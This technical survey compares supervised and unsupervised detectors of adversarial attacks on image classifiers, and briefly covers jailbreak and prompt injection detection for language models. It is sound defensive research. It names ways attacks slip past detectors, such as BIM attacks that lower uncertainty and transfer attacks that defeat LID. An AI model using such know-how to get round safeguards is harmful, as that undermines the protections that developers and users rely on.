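# Detecting attacks on AI models with and without attack examples in training

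## What does it mean for a detector never to see an attack?

Attack detection is a way to protect an AI model without changing it. A separate program, the detector, judges whether someone built each input to make the model misbehave. It lets clean inputs through and rejects the others or sends them to a person for review. Developers train detectors in two broad ways. A supervised detector learns from clean inputs and labelled attacks, much as a spam filter learns from wanted and unwanted mail. An unsupervised detector learns from clean inputs alone and flags any input that seems too different from them.

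The argument for leaving attacks out of training is that attackers keep inventing methods, and a detector trained on five of them may learn little more than the quirks of those five. A detector trained only on clean inputs cannot overfit to an attack, but it also misses whatever attack examples could have taught it. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger. Experiments could settle this, but researchers use quite different definitions of what counts as having seen an attack.

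### Scores, thresholds and errors

The detector gives every input $x$ a score $s(x)$, higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Two rates describe how well this works. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, write them as follows, where $y=1$ marks an anomaly (here, an attack) and $y=0$ a normal input:

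$$\mathrm{TPR}=P[s(x)>\tau \mid y=1], \qquad \mathrm{FPR}=P[s(x)>\tau \mid y=0]$$

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

Suppose a detector gives five clean inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four attacks scores of 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four attacks and one of the five clean inputs, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. With a threshold of 0.75, it no longer flags any clean inputs, but it also misses the attack that scored 0.6, so its detection rate drops to 50%.

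Many papers report the AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 4 attacks and 5 clean inputs in the example form 20 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. The number is convenient but can mislead. A second detector that scores every attack above four of the clean inputs and below the fifth has a slightly lower AUROC of 16/20, or 0.80. Yet at a false positive rate of 20% it catches every attack and beats the first detector, while at a false positive rate of zero it catches none.

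Ye and colleagues therefore aim for the highest detection rate under a fixed cap on false positives. A developer needs only clean data to set the threshold. For a cap of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of a held-out clean sample stays below. This lets the developer choose the false positive rate in advance, provided that later traffic resembles the sample, but measuring the detection rate requires attacks.

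Papers differ on which attacks to count when measuring detection rates. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of detectors for image classifiers, counts only attacks that fool the model, so a failed attack doesn't affect the detection rate, whether or not the detector flagged it.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the attacker looks for an $x'$ that is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ but gets a different label from the model. People often cannot see the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, mentions attacks that made a vision system mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made self-driving cars swerve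 into the oncoming lane.

Many papers use the same five image attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel in a single step, in the direction that raises the model's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step several times in smaller increments. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is also iterative but starts from a random point near the image, and it may restart from several such points to find a stronger attack. These three usually limit how much any one pixel can change. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between two of the model's classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack also keeps the total change small, but balances this against how confidently the model misclassifies the image, and the attacker can set a higher confidence level.

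None of these attacks is recent, but *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still includes PGD and a self-tuning variant of it. FGSM, BIM and PGD are closely related, so each is hardly new to a detector trained on one of the others.

Language models face different attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get help that the model's developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt. They trace the weakness to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that also makes SQL injection attacks on databases possible.

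An adversarial image stays within a measurable distance of the clean image it was made from, but a jailbreak may not have an original and can be any length or style. For a language model, clean data means harmless prompts, and many of those are strange too.

### One practice, several names

Researchers use the terms for these training setups inconsistently. Ye and colleagues note in footnotes that some authors call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised" while others call it "unsupervised", and that training on normal data plus some labelled anomalies is called "semi-supervised" by some and "supervised" by others. So "semi-supervised" can mean that the detector was trained on no anomalies or on a few, which is the distinction at issue here. "One-class" is clearer because it means that all the training examples come from one class, the clean one.

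Researchers who work on adversarial images mostly use "unsupervised" to mean training on clean data alone, without attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it this way, as does *MEAD* (2022), a framework for evaluating detectors. The word is a little inexact, because someone has to confirm that the data is clean, and many of these detectors also use the images' class labels (dog, ship, truck).

Whether a detector is supervised depends on how its developers fitted it, and the same measurement can be used in both supervised and unsupervised detectors. For example, the Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from the average for each class, allowing for the spread of the data. *Provable Adversarial Detection* estimates the averages and spreads from clean training data and uses the distance to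 the nearest class directly as the score. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) lists the original version as supervised because Lee's team trained a classifier on the distances.

*An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) tests two measures with and without attacks in training, the Mahalanobis measure and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Both measures had noticeably higher AUROCs when training included attacks. The paper warns that such results can give "a false sense of security", since a defender cannot know in advance which algorithm an attacker will use.

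### Degrees of exposure

Between a detector whose developers never touched an attack and one that trained on a whole library of them lie several intermediate arrangements:

1. Clean data for everything. The developers train the detector, choose its settings and place its threshold without using any attacks.
2. Clean data for training, attacks for the settings. The detector fits itself to clean inputs, but its developers pick the layer, feature size or smoothing that catches the most attacks. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports the Mahalanobis method in this way, with the best values from the range that Lee's team had explored. The method's results were less close to perfect on attack types that Lee's team had not included, which may mean that settings can overfit too.
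3. Synthetic anomalies. The developers make or collect inputs that are neither clean nor real attacks and train against those, in the hope of a tighter notion of what is normal. Outlier exposure, which uses a broad set of unrelated inputs, belongs here.
4. A weak or related attack. The training includes some adversarial inputs, but milder than those in the test or with a different aim.
5. One attack. For their "unknown attack" scenario, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, fitted both the settings and the weights of their detectors on FGSM and then applied them to other attacks.
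6. Many attacks. The developers train the detector on examples from a wide range of methods. Cheng and colleagues argue that a supervised detector needs this breadth, because otherwise it will do poorly on attacks that were missing from its training.

Under a strict reading of "never", the defender must use only clean data for everything. Aldahdooh and colleagues define unsupervised detection this way, requiring the defender to consider only clean data in both designing and training the detector. Much of the literature drops the requirement for design.

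### Two borderline cases

Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, train on adversarial images but still call their method unsupervised. They retrain the classifier itself so that attacks are detectable from its outputs. A classifier produces one raw output per class. For a picture of a dog, the dog output is the "true" one and the rest are "false". The retraining adds a loss that pushes all the false outputs towards a common value, so that an attacker can hardly move them and can only push the true output down. The system then flags an image if its highest raw output falls below one threshold or its lowest falls below another.

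This did not work well with clean images alone. When an attack lowered the true output, another output rose in its place, and the image looked normal again. The fix was to attack 10% of the images in each training batch with a five-step PGD attack that lowers the true output, and to penalise the model if any false output rose in response. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and every attack in the table could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

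| | Without attacked images in training | With attacked images in training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD detection rate | 23.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepFool detection rate | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| AutoAttack detection rate | 99% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 2.5% |

Chyou and colleagues give three reasons for the label. First, the model never learns to tell attacked images from clean ones, because the attacked images enter only the loss on the false outputs. Second, the training attack is weaker than the usual ten-step version and is not one of the attacks in the test. Third, the detector works on every white-box attack (one by someone who knows the model completely) that they tried, whereas supervised detectors, they write, cannot handle unknown attacks.

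The point about the loss is fair, because this is not a classifier of attacks in the ordinary sense. The other arguments are less persuasive. The training attack is still PGD, with the same per-pixel limit as one of the PGD attacks in the test, though it has a different objective and runs for a different length of time. The last argument is circular. If a detector counts as unsupervised whenever it generalises, then by definition no supervised detector can generalise, and we can't test whether any do.

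This detector was trained on a weak, related attack, and that exposure probably accounts for much of its performance. It is hard to say exactly how much, because the false positive rates in the two columns differ, and a looser threshold might have let the version trained without attacks catch some of the attacks it missed. Training on a mild form of PGD even helped against DeepFool, which works on a different principle.

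Chyou and colleagues measured the 2.5% false positive rate only on images that the model had classified correctly before any attack, and they set both thresholds from the model's outputs on the CIFAR-10 test images. A user of the system would also encounter images that the model misclassifies. Their classifier gets about 86% right, and they note that misclassified images tend to have low top outputs, sometimes below the threshold. Even if the detector flagged every misclassified image, the false positive rate over all clean images would be at most about 16%.

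Cheng and colleagues present the opposite case. Their detector looks for small statistical disturbances in an image and in the model's response to it. It trains only on clean images, but the team ran a grid search over its settings and reported the best performance. They also chose the sizes of its two feature sets by AUROC over all eight test attacks. Computing AUROC requires attack examples, so the team designed the detector using the same attacks they later tested it on.

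Choosing the settings this way probably inflates the result somewhat, though perhaps not by much. Doubling one of the feature sets from 16 to 32 dimensions raised the overall AUROC from 0.939 to 0.949, and doubling it again made no difference. The detector is unsupervised by the usual definition, which requires clean training data, but not by the stricter definition of Aldahdooh and colleagues. A better procedure would choose the settings on clean data, or on one attack and then leave that attack out of the test.

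### What would count as a match

Take a supervised detector and an unsupervised one, and set both thresholds so that each has the same false positive rate $\alpha$. For a given attack $b$, the gap between them is

$$\Delta(b,\alpha)=\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{supervised}}(b,\alpha)-\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{unsupervised}}(b,\alpha)$$

Ye and colleagues study this kind of difference, which they call relative scoring bias. The unsupervised detector does about as well as the other detector on attack $b$ if the gap is near zero, and better if the gap is negative.

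The answer can change with $b$. An attack may be in the supervised detector's training data, similar to one that is, or of a new kind, and averaging over all three cases can hide a large gap in either direction.

The result of comparing two detectors can also change with $\alpha$. Against 100-step PGD, Chyou and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.1% for their own detector at a false positive rate of 2.5%, and 100% for NIC, an earlier detector, at a false positive rate of 10.08%. These figures don't show which detector is better at the same false positive rate.

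A fair test gives the supervised and unsupervised detectors the same features, because a supervised detector with rich features will beat an unsupervised one with poor features whether or not seeing attacks helps. Even then, the size of the gap depends on which features are used. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, removing attacks from the training data reduced the performance of the paper's own measure, which describes the shape of the network's activity on an input, by about a sixth as much as it did for LID and Mahalanobis. Whether the two kinds of detector match therefore depends on the attacks, the false positive rate and the features.

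## How can a detector work from clean data alone?

A detector for adversarial images has two parts, which developers can build separately. The first is a feature: a measurement of the image, or of the model's response to it, that manipulation should disturb. The second is a decision rule that turns the measurement into a score. Cheng and colleagues write the combination as

$$s(x)=D(f(x))$$

where $f$ reduces the image to a short list of numbers and $D$ rates how suspicious those numbers are. Developers can fit $D$ to labelled attacks or to clean data alone without touching $f$, which is why one feature can have both a supervised and an unsupervised variant.

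### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, begin with an ordinary image classifier and take the activations of its second-to-last layer, a vector $h(x)$. From the $N$ clean training images they compute the mean vector of each class $c$, which has $N_c$ images, and one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

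$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

The feature is the squared distance from a new image to the nearest class mean, scaled by the inverse of that covariance:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

The scaling makes a shift count for more in directions where clean images vary little. Suppose $h$ has two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 4 and 0.04 within each class. An image one unit from the mean along the first entry has a squared distance of 1/4, or 0.25, while an image one unit away along the second has a squared distance of 1/0.04, or 25. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases.

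The shared covariance has a theoretical motive. If every class formed a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, the probability of each class given $h(x)$ would have exactly the form that a classifier's softmax layer computes (softmax turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1). Lee and colleagues infer from this that a trained classifier's activations might be Gaussian. The softmax form doesn't prove that they are, since other distributions lead to the same form. But Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

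Nothing up to this point involves an attack. Attacks come in because Lee and colleagues measure the distance at several layers and need a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. They fit the weights by logistic regression, which models the probability of an attack as

$$P(\text{attack}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\, d_\ell(x)\right)}$$

and for this they use a tenth of the test images along with attacked images. The same data settle the size of a small nudge that moves every image slightly towards its nearest class before the measurement, which helped to separate normal from abnormal images. So the attacks determine one weight per layer, the offset $b$ and a setting or two. The means and covariances, which are far more numerous, come from clean images. A detector like this has less room to overfit than a deep network trained on attacked images, though the weights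 can still favour whichever layers one particular attack disturbs.

The unsupervised variant keeps the distances and replaces the regression. Cheng and colleagues tried two standard rules. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump $K$ on each clean image's list of distances $z_i$ and averages the bumps, so that the density is high where clean images are common:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(z-z_i),\qquad s(x)=-\log\hat p(z(x))$$

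A one-class SVM (support vector machine) instead learns a boundary around most of the clean points and scores an image by how far outside that boundary the image falls. With either rule, the threshold again comes from the scores of held-out clean images, and it is only a rough estimate. With 1,000 such images and a target false positive rate of 1%, only ten score above the threshold, so the true rate could well be 0.5% or 1.5%.

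Clean data alone doesn't show whether attacks raise or lower a feature. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution on clean images and an attack raises it by 2. At a false positive rate of 5%, a rule that flags only high values has its threshold at 1.64 and catches 64% of the attacks. A rule based on a density estimate also flags unusually low values, which make up half of its false positives. At the same false positive rate, it flags anything beyond 1.96 in either direction and catches 52%. If the feature is a distance, developers can avoid this loss by assuming that attacks always raise it and using the distance itself as the score. The detector then relies on an assumption about attacks, even though its training data contains none.

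### Local intrinsic dimensionality

An image can have plenty of clean neighbours close by and still sit among them in an odd way. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the length of a line segment, quadruples the area of a disc and multiplies the volume of a ball by eight, and the exponents 1, 2 and 3 are the dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the exponent around an image from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

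$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=\frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. In a high-dimensional region, most of the space within a given radius is near the edge, so the neighbours are all almost equally far away.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the advantage of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) over density measures with one normal and one adversarial point. Both have 50 neighbours nearby, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density, but the LID is about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

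Their explanation assumes that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. An attacker can usually change every pixel, so the perturbation has far more degrees of freedom than the surface has dimensions and will probably push the image slightly off it. The attacked image then has neighbours from more than one part of the data, which together span more dimensions than any part does alone. This effect is likely but not guaranteed, and the estimator has to detect it from a few dozen distances.

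At each layer, Ma and colleagues measure the distances between an image's activations and those of a random batch of 100 clean images. They count 26 layers in their CIFAR-10 network, including the input, so each image gets 26 LID values, each computed from its 20 nearest neighbours. They then train a logistic regression to separate attacked images from both clean images and clean images with random noise of the same size as the attack. Including the noisy images trains it not to treat every disturbance as an attack. The LID values also depend on the attacks, because the team chose the number of neighbours that gave the highest AUROC averaged over all five attacks.

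Cheng and colleagues built the unsupervised variant by fitting a density estimate or a one-class SVM to the LID values of clean images. The training data therefore leaves out noisy images as well as attacks. Because the detector isn't trained to ignore noise, it may give a grainy but harmless photograph as high an anomaly score as an attack.

### Rebuilding or simplifying the image

Distances and LID are statistical measures. Aldahdooh and colleagues also list techniques such as denoisers, consistency checks and network invariants, which often need only a very simple decision rule.

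Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. They train it on normal images only, so it gets good at rebuilding those. The feature is the reconstruction error

$$E(x)=\lVert x-\mathrm{ae}(x)\rVert_p$$

and the detector flags an image if the error is too high. Meng and Chen set the threshold on normal images too. Two versions of the error cover different kinds of change: $p=1$ averages over all pixels, while $p=2$ gives more weight to the largest differences.

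Small perturbations can leave the reconstruction error small, so MagNet also runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and compares the two sets of class probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A normal image should get nearly the same probabilities both times. But classifiers are often so confident that a large change in their raw outputs barely changes the probabilities. For example, if there are two classes and the gap between their raw outputs shrinks from 10 to 4 after reconstruction, the top probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.982. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw outputs by a constant $T>1$ before computing the probabilities. With $T=10$, the top probability falls from 0.73 to 0.60.

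MagNet rejects an image if any of its detectors does, so two detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each can together reject up to 2% of clean images. MagNet sends a rebuilt version of each image that passes to the classifier. The rebuilding is meant to remove small perturbations that the detectors missed.

Feature squeezing compares predictions too, but the simplification needs no training. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce the number of colour levels or smooth the image, then measure how far the classifier's probabilities $g$ move:

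$$s(x)=\max_j\,\lVert g(x)-g(\mathrm{squeeze}_j(x))\rVert_1$$

The score runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another after it. Xu and colleagues take the maximum over several squeezers because different squeezers work against different attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding each to black or white undoes a change of 0.3 to any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding can't undo an attack that changes a few pixels completely, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings, often can. The drawback of taking the maximum is that it also picks out the squeezer that does the most damage to a clean image.

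The threshold is the score that at most 5% of legitimate images exceed. The results for single squeezers on CIFAR-10 show how much such a threshold can reveal about a feature:

| Squeezer | Threshold from clean images | Share of successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels per colour channel (1 bit) | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| 32 levels per colour channel (5 bits) | 0.33 | 31% |
| Median filter over 2×2 pixels | 1.13 | 84% |

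Clean images are enough to rule out the 1-bit squeezer. It changes the model's predictions on so many of them that the threshold has to be set close to the maximum score of 2, and almost no attack can exceed it. But someone with only clean images would probably have wrongly chosen the 32-level squeezer over the median filter, because it changes predictions on clean images much less. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds without attacks, but they report the combination of squeezers that detected the most attacks, so they still used attacks to choose the squeezers.

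### Checking layers and neighbours

An attacked image looks like its true class, but the network classifies it as another, so something unusual must happen inside the network. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) looks for it with two kinds of "invariants", which are probability models fitted to benign inputs. A value invariant describes the activations that normally occur within one layer. A provenance invariant describes how the neurons active in one layer normally lead to those active in the next. An attack might produce an ordinary dog-like pattern in one layer and an ordinary ship-like pattern in the next. Neither pattern would violate a value invariant, but the step from one to the other would be rare and so violate a provenance invariant. The detector checks an input against each model separately, then combines the results into one decision.

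This approach doesn't require the perturbation to be small. Ma and colleagues also tested attacks that brighten the whole image or add black specks resembling dirt on the lens. These changes are plainly visible, and the resulting pixel values can be far from the original's.

A different check looks at the image's surroundings. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, describe a detector called BEYOND that makes 50 altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours. The copies go to a second network, which has learned by self-supervision, that is, without class labels, to give an image and its altered copies similar internal representations. A small classification layer on top of this network supplies labels. The detector then proceeds as follows:

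1. It counts how many of the 50 copies receive the same label from the second network as the original received from the protected classifier.
2. It counts how many copies have a representation close enough to that of the original, by cosine similarity.
3. It rejects the image if either count falls below its threshold. He and colleagues set the thresholds on clean images, at a false positive rate of 5%.

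He and colleagues support this with a linear approximation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shift that the attack causes in the original's representation and $m$ the shift that remains in an altered copy. If the two representations would otherwise nearly coincide, the attack puts them about $\lVert\varepsilon-m\rVert$ apart, which is at least $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert-\lVert m\rVert$. For example, an attack that moves the original by 10 and the copy by 4 leaves them at least 6 apart. The alteration must weaken the attack, because the gap would vanish if the copy moved just as far in the same direction. He and colleagues cite earlier work to support the claim that alterations do this, and they found that rotation and colour changes were the most effective.

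The label check also has a weakness on clean images. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the protected classifier is right 80.9% of the time and the second network 68.3%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 12.6% of clean images, so the label check has to tolerate a lot of disagreement to keep false positives at 5%.

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) trains the features used for detection, still without attack examples. Its method, U-CAN, leaves the protected model unchanged and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of many layers (16 in ResNet-50, a standard classifier). Each auxiliary network compresses its layer's activations into a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere, and learns a centre on that sphere for every class.

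The training uses ArcFace, a loss from face recognition. ArcFace replaces $\cos\theta$ with $\cos(\theta+m)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between an image and the centre of its class and $m$ is a fixed margin. This treats the image as further from the centre than it is, so the network has to pull each class into a tighter cluster to compensate. Mizrahi and colleagues expect small perturbations to show up more clearly against tight clusters.

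They also choose the layers without using attack examples. For each layer, they compare how similar clean validation images are to their own class centre and to the other centres, and keep the layers where the difference is large. The decision rule, which they call the aggregator, can be an existing method. For example, the rule in Deep k-Nearest Neighbours compares an image's neighbours at several layers with those of stored clean images and produces a p-value. A low p-value suggests an attack.

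The ArcFace loss rewards tight clusters of clean images but has no term for perturbations. If an attack moved an image fully into the wrong class's cluster at some layer, the image would look normal at that layer. Using many layers helps because the image may not yet have reached the wrong cluster at earlier ones.

### The least significant components

Most of these features are supported by an intuition and an experiment, but Cheng and colleagues give a short derivation for one half of their detector, HEAD. The derivation starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in which clean images vary and orders them by variance, from the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ down. People usually keep the first few directions because these carry the broad shapes and shading, but HEAD keeps the last 32. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours,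 so the directions with the least variance are mostly fine-grained, rapidly alternating patterns, where a little added noise stands out.

Let $p_i=x^\top v_i$ be a clean image's coordinate along direction $i$, with variance $\lambda_i$. A perturbation $\Delta x$ changes the coordinate by $\Delta p_i=\Delta x^\top v_i$. If the perturbation is independent of the image, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i+\Delta p_i)=\lambda_i+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta p_i)\le\lambda_i+\mathbb{E}[(\Delta p_i)^2]\le\lambda_i+\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$$

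The first inequality holds because a variance is never larger than the mean square. The second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, given that $v_i$ has length 1 and that the attack uses the same total budget on every image. Dividing by the clean variance gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i+\Delta p_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}\le 1+\frac{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Cheng and colleagues print this ratio without the square, but their preceding steps lead to the squared form. For a perturbation with a squared norm of 0.1, the bound is 1.01 in a direction with eigenvalue 10, so the attack can raise the variance by at most 1% and will be practically invisible. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, the bound is 11.

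This is an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack shows up at all. The squares of a perturbation's components in all directions add up to $\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$, so the perturbation cannot reach the limit in every direction at once. An FGSM attack that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a squared norm of about 3. Spread evenly, that is about 0.001 per direction, which stands out only where the eigenvalue is around 0.001 or smaller. The case for HEAD therefore also depends on a measurement by Cheng and colleagues, who found that FGSM came much closer to the limit than random noise did in the least significant directions.

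The independence assumption is false for most attacks, because the attacker computes the perturbation from the image. The variance then also includes twice the covariance of $p_i$ and $\Delta p_i$, which can be positive or negative. If $\Delta p_i$ has a variance of 0.1, the ratio can lie anywhere between 0.81 and 1.21 at eigenvalue 10, and between 4.7 and 17.3 at eigenvalue 0.01, depending on the correlation. The ratio can therefore fall below the bound of 11, but the small eigenvalues are still a much better place to look for attacks.

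The same kind of density estimate did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.50) when it used only the 32 most significant components, the ordinary end of the scale.

The other half of HEAD measures how sharply the model's loss curves around the image. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, and an attack changes the image to raise the loss with fixed weights. Earlier research had linked the curvature of the loss to how well a model generalises, and Cheng and colleagues guessed from this symmetry that attacked images would sit at unusually curved places. Curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

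$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Cheng and colleagues use a faster approximation and add up the absolute values of its entries to get a single number. They do the same for the outputs of the network's intermediate layers, which gives 13 numbers in all without needing the true label.

These 13 curvature numbers are added to the 32 components, and a density estimate or one-class SVM learns what is normal for the combined list. The curvature numbers have no derivation comparable to the one for the components, but adding them improved detection. Over all eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.885 with the components alone, 0.860 with the curvature alone and 0.949 with both.

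### The trace an attack must leave

All these methods assume that attacks leave a trace in the feature and that clean inputs rarely show the same trace. Clean data can test only the second assumption. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the clean scores fixes the false positive rate at, say, 5%, whatever the feature measures. If attacked images have the same score distribution as clean ones, the detection rate is also 5%, and clean data alone can't reveal this.

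Some attacks shift a feature in the opposite direction from the one a detector expects. One older feature measures uncertainty by how much a classifier's predictions vary when random neurons are switched off. Most attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, where predictions are unstable. One version of BIM runs for a fixed number of steps (50 in Ma and colleagues' experiments on LID) and ends up so deep inside the wrong class that predictions can be more stable than for a normal image. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier result in which only 4% of these attacks had higher uncertainty than normal images, against at least 74.7% for the other attacks. A rule that flags only high uncertainty therefore misses nearly all of these BIM attacks. A density estimate also reacts to unusually low uncertainty, so it could still catch some of them if predictions on clean images are rarely that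 stable.

The trace can also depend on how the attacker made the example. Attackers without access to a model often build their examples against another model, because many of these will fool both. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective on such examples for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This failure can't be predicted from the argument that perturbations push an image off the surface of natural images, because that argument doesn't depend on which model the example was built against.

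## Why might training on attacks make a detector worse?

A detector could learn much from labelled attacks that it can't learn from clean data, such as which features an attack disturbs and in which direction. Many developers still leave attacks out of training. Aldahdooh and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that supervised detectors generally do better, but only on the attacks they were trained on. They recommend that researchers concentrate on unsupervised detectors. Mizrahi and colleagues also mention better generalisation and less computation as reasons for training without attack examples.

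### The argument and its premises

Written out, the overfitting argument has four premises:

1. The attacks in the training data are a biased sample of the attacks that the detector will face.
2. The detector learns whatever separates that sample from clean data.
3. Future attacks differ from the sample in those respects.
4. Clean data do not depend on the attack, so a detector trained on them alone cannot have this bias.

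The training examples usually lack some kinds of attack that the detector will face. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that researchers keep finding new classes of jailbreak as more applications use language models. Such gaps are less likely where most attackers copy published tools, because the defender can run the same tools. A sample can also be misleading because it is small. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), unsupervised methods worked best until the training data contained at least 20 to 50 anomalies. More examples of the same kinds of attack help when the sample is small, but they don't fill in the missing kinds.

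*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) recounts a finding that illustrates the second premise, from the developers of PIGuard, a prompt injection detector. A classifier trained only on injection text can learn to treat the attackers' vocabulary as a sign of malice and then reject harmless prompts that contain the same words. But a detector may also learn a feature that many attacks share. In that case the second premise holds and the third fails, because a new attack can look quite different to a person and still disturb the feature that the detector uses. The next section examines how often this happens with real image attacks.

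The fourth premise is only partly right, because clean data can change even though attackers don't change what harmless users write. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors on a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and then measured the rate on prompts from real chatbot users. One of the detectors, MTK, is designed for defenders who have no jailbreak examples (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026). Its false positive rate on the real prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The rate for a supervised classifier was between 12.4% and 19.8%, so the shift in clean data doesn't favour either kind of detector.

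Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that the unsupervised detector is better. For example, a detector that flags 5% of inputs at random has no bias towards any attack, but it catches only 5% of each.

### What a supervised detector approximates

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of clean inputs and $a(x)$ the density of the training attacks. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of the training data, a flexible classifier with enough examples approaches

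$$P(\text{attack}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,a(x)}{\pi\,a(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio $a(x)/p(x)$ and depends on nothing else about $x$. Putting a threshold on the classifier's output therefore amounts to putting one on the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_a(x)=\frac{a(x)}{p(x)}$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test catches more of attack $a$ than the likelihood ratio test does at the same false positive rate. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue on similar grounds that likelihood ratios are the principled way to detect unfamiliar inputs, not merely a fix for methods that use the density of normal data.

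The lemma's guarantee covers only the attack in the numerator. For a different attack $b$, the best test is $b(x)/p(x)$, and $a(x)/p(x)$ can do worse than chance. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with blood pressure. Suppose every sick patient in the training data has high blood pressure, and a new patient's is dangerously low. Few healthy people have such a low reading, but almost none of the known sick patients do, so the ratio strongly favours "healthy". The paper calls this false negative modelling.

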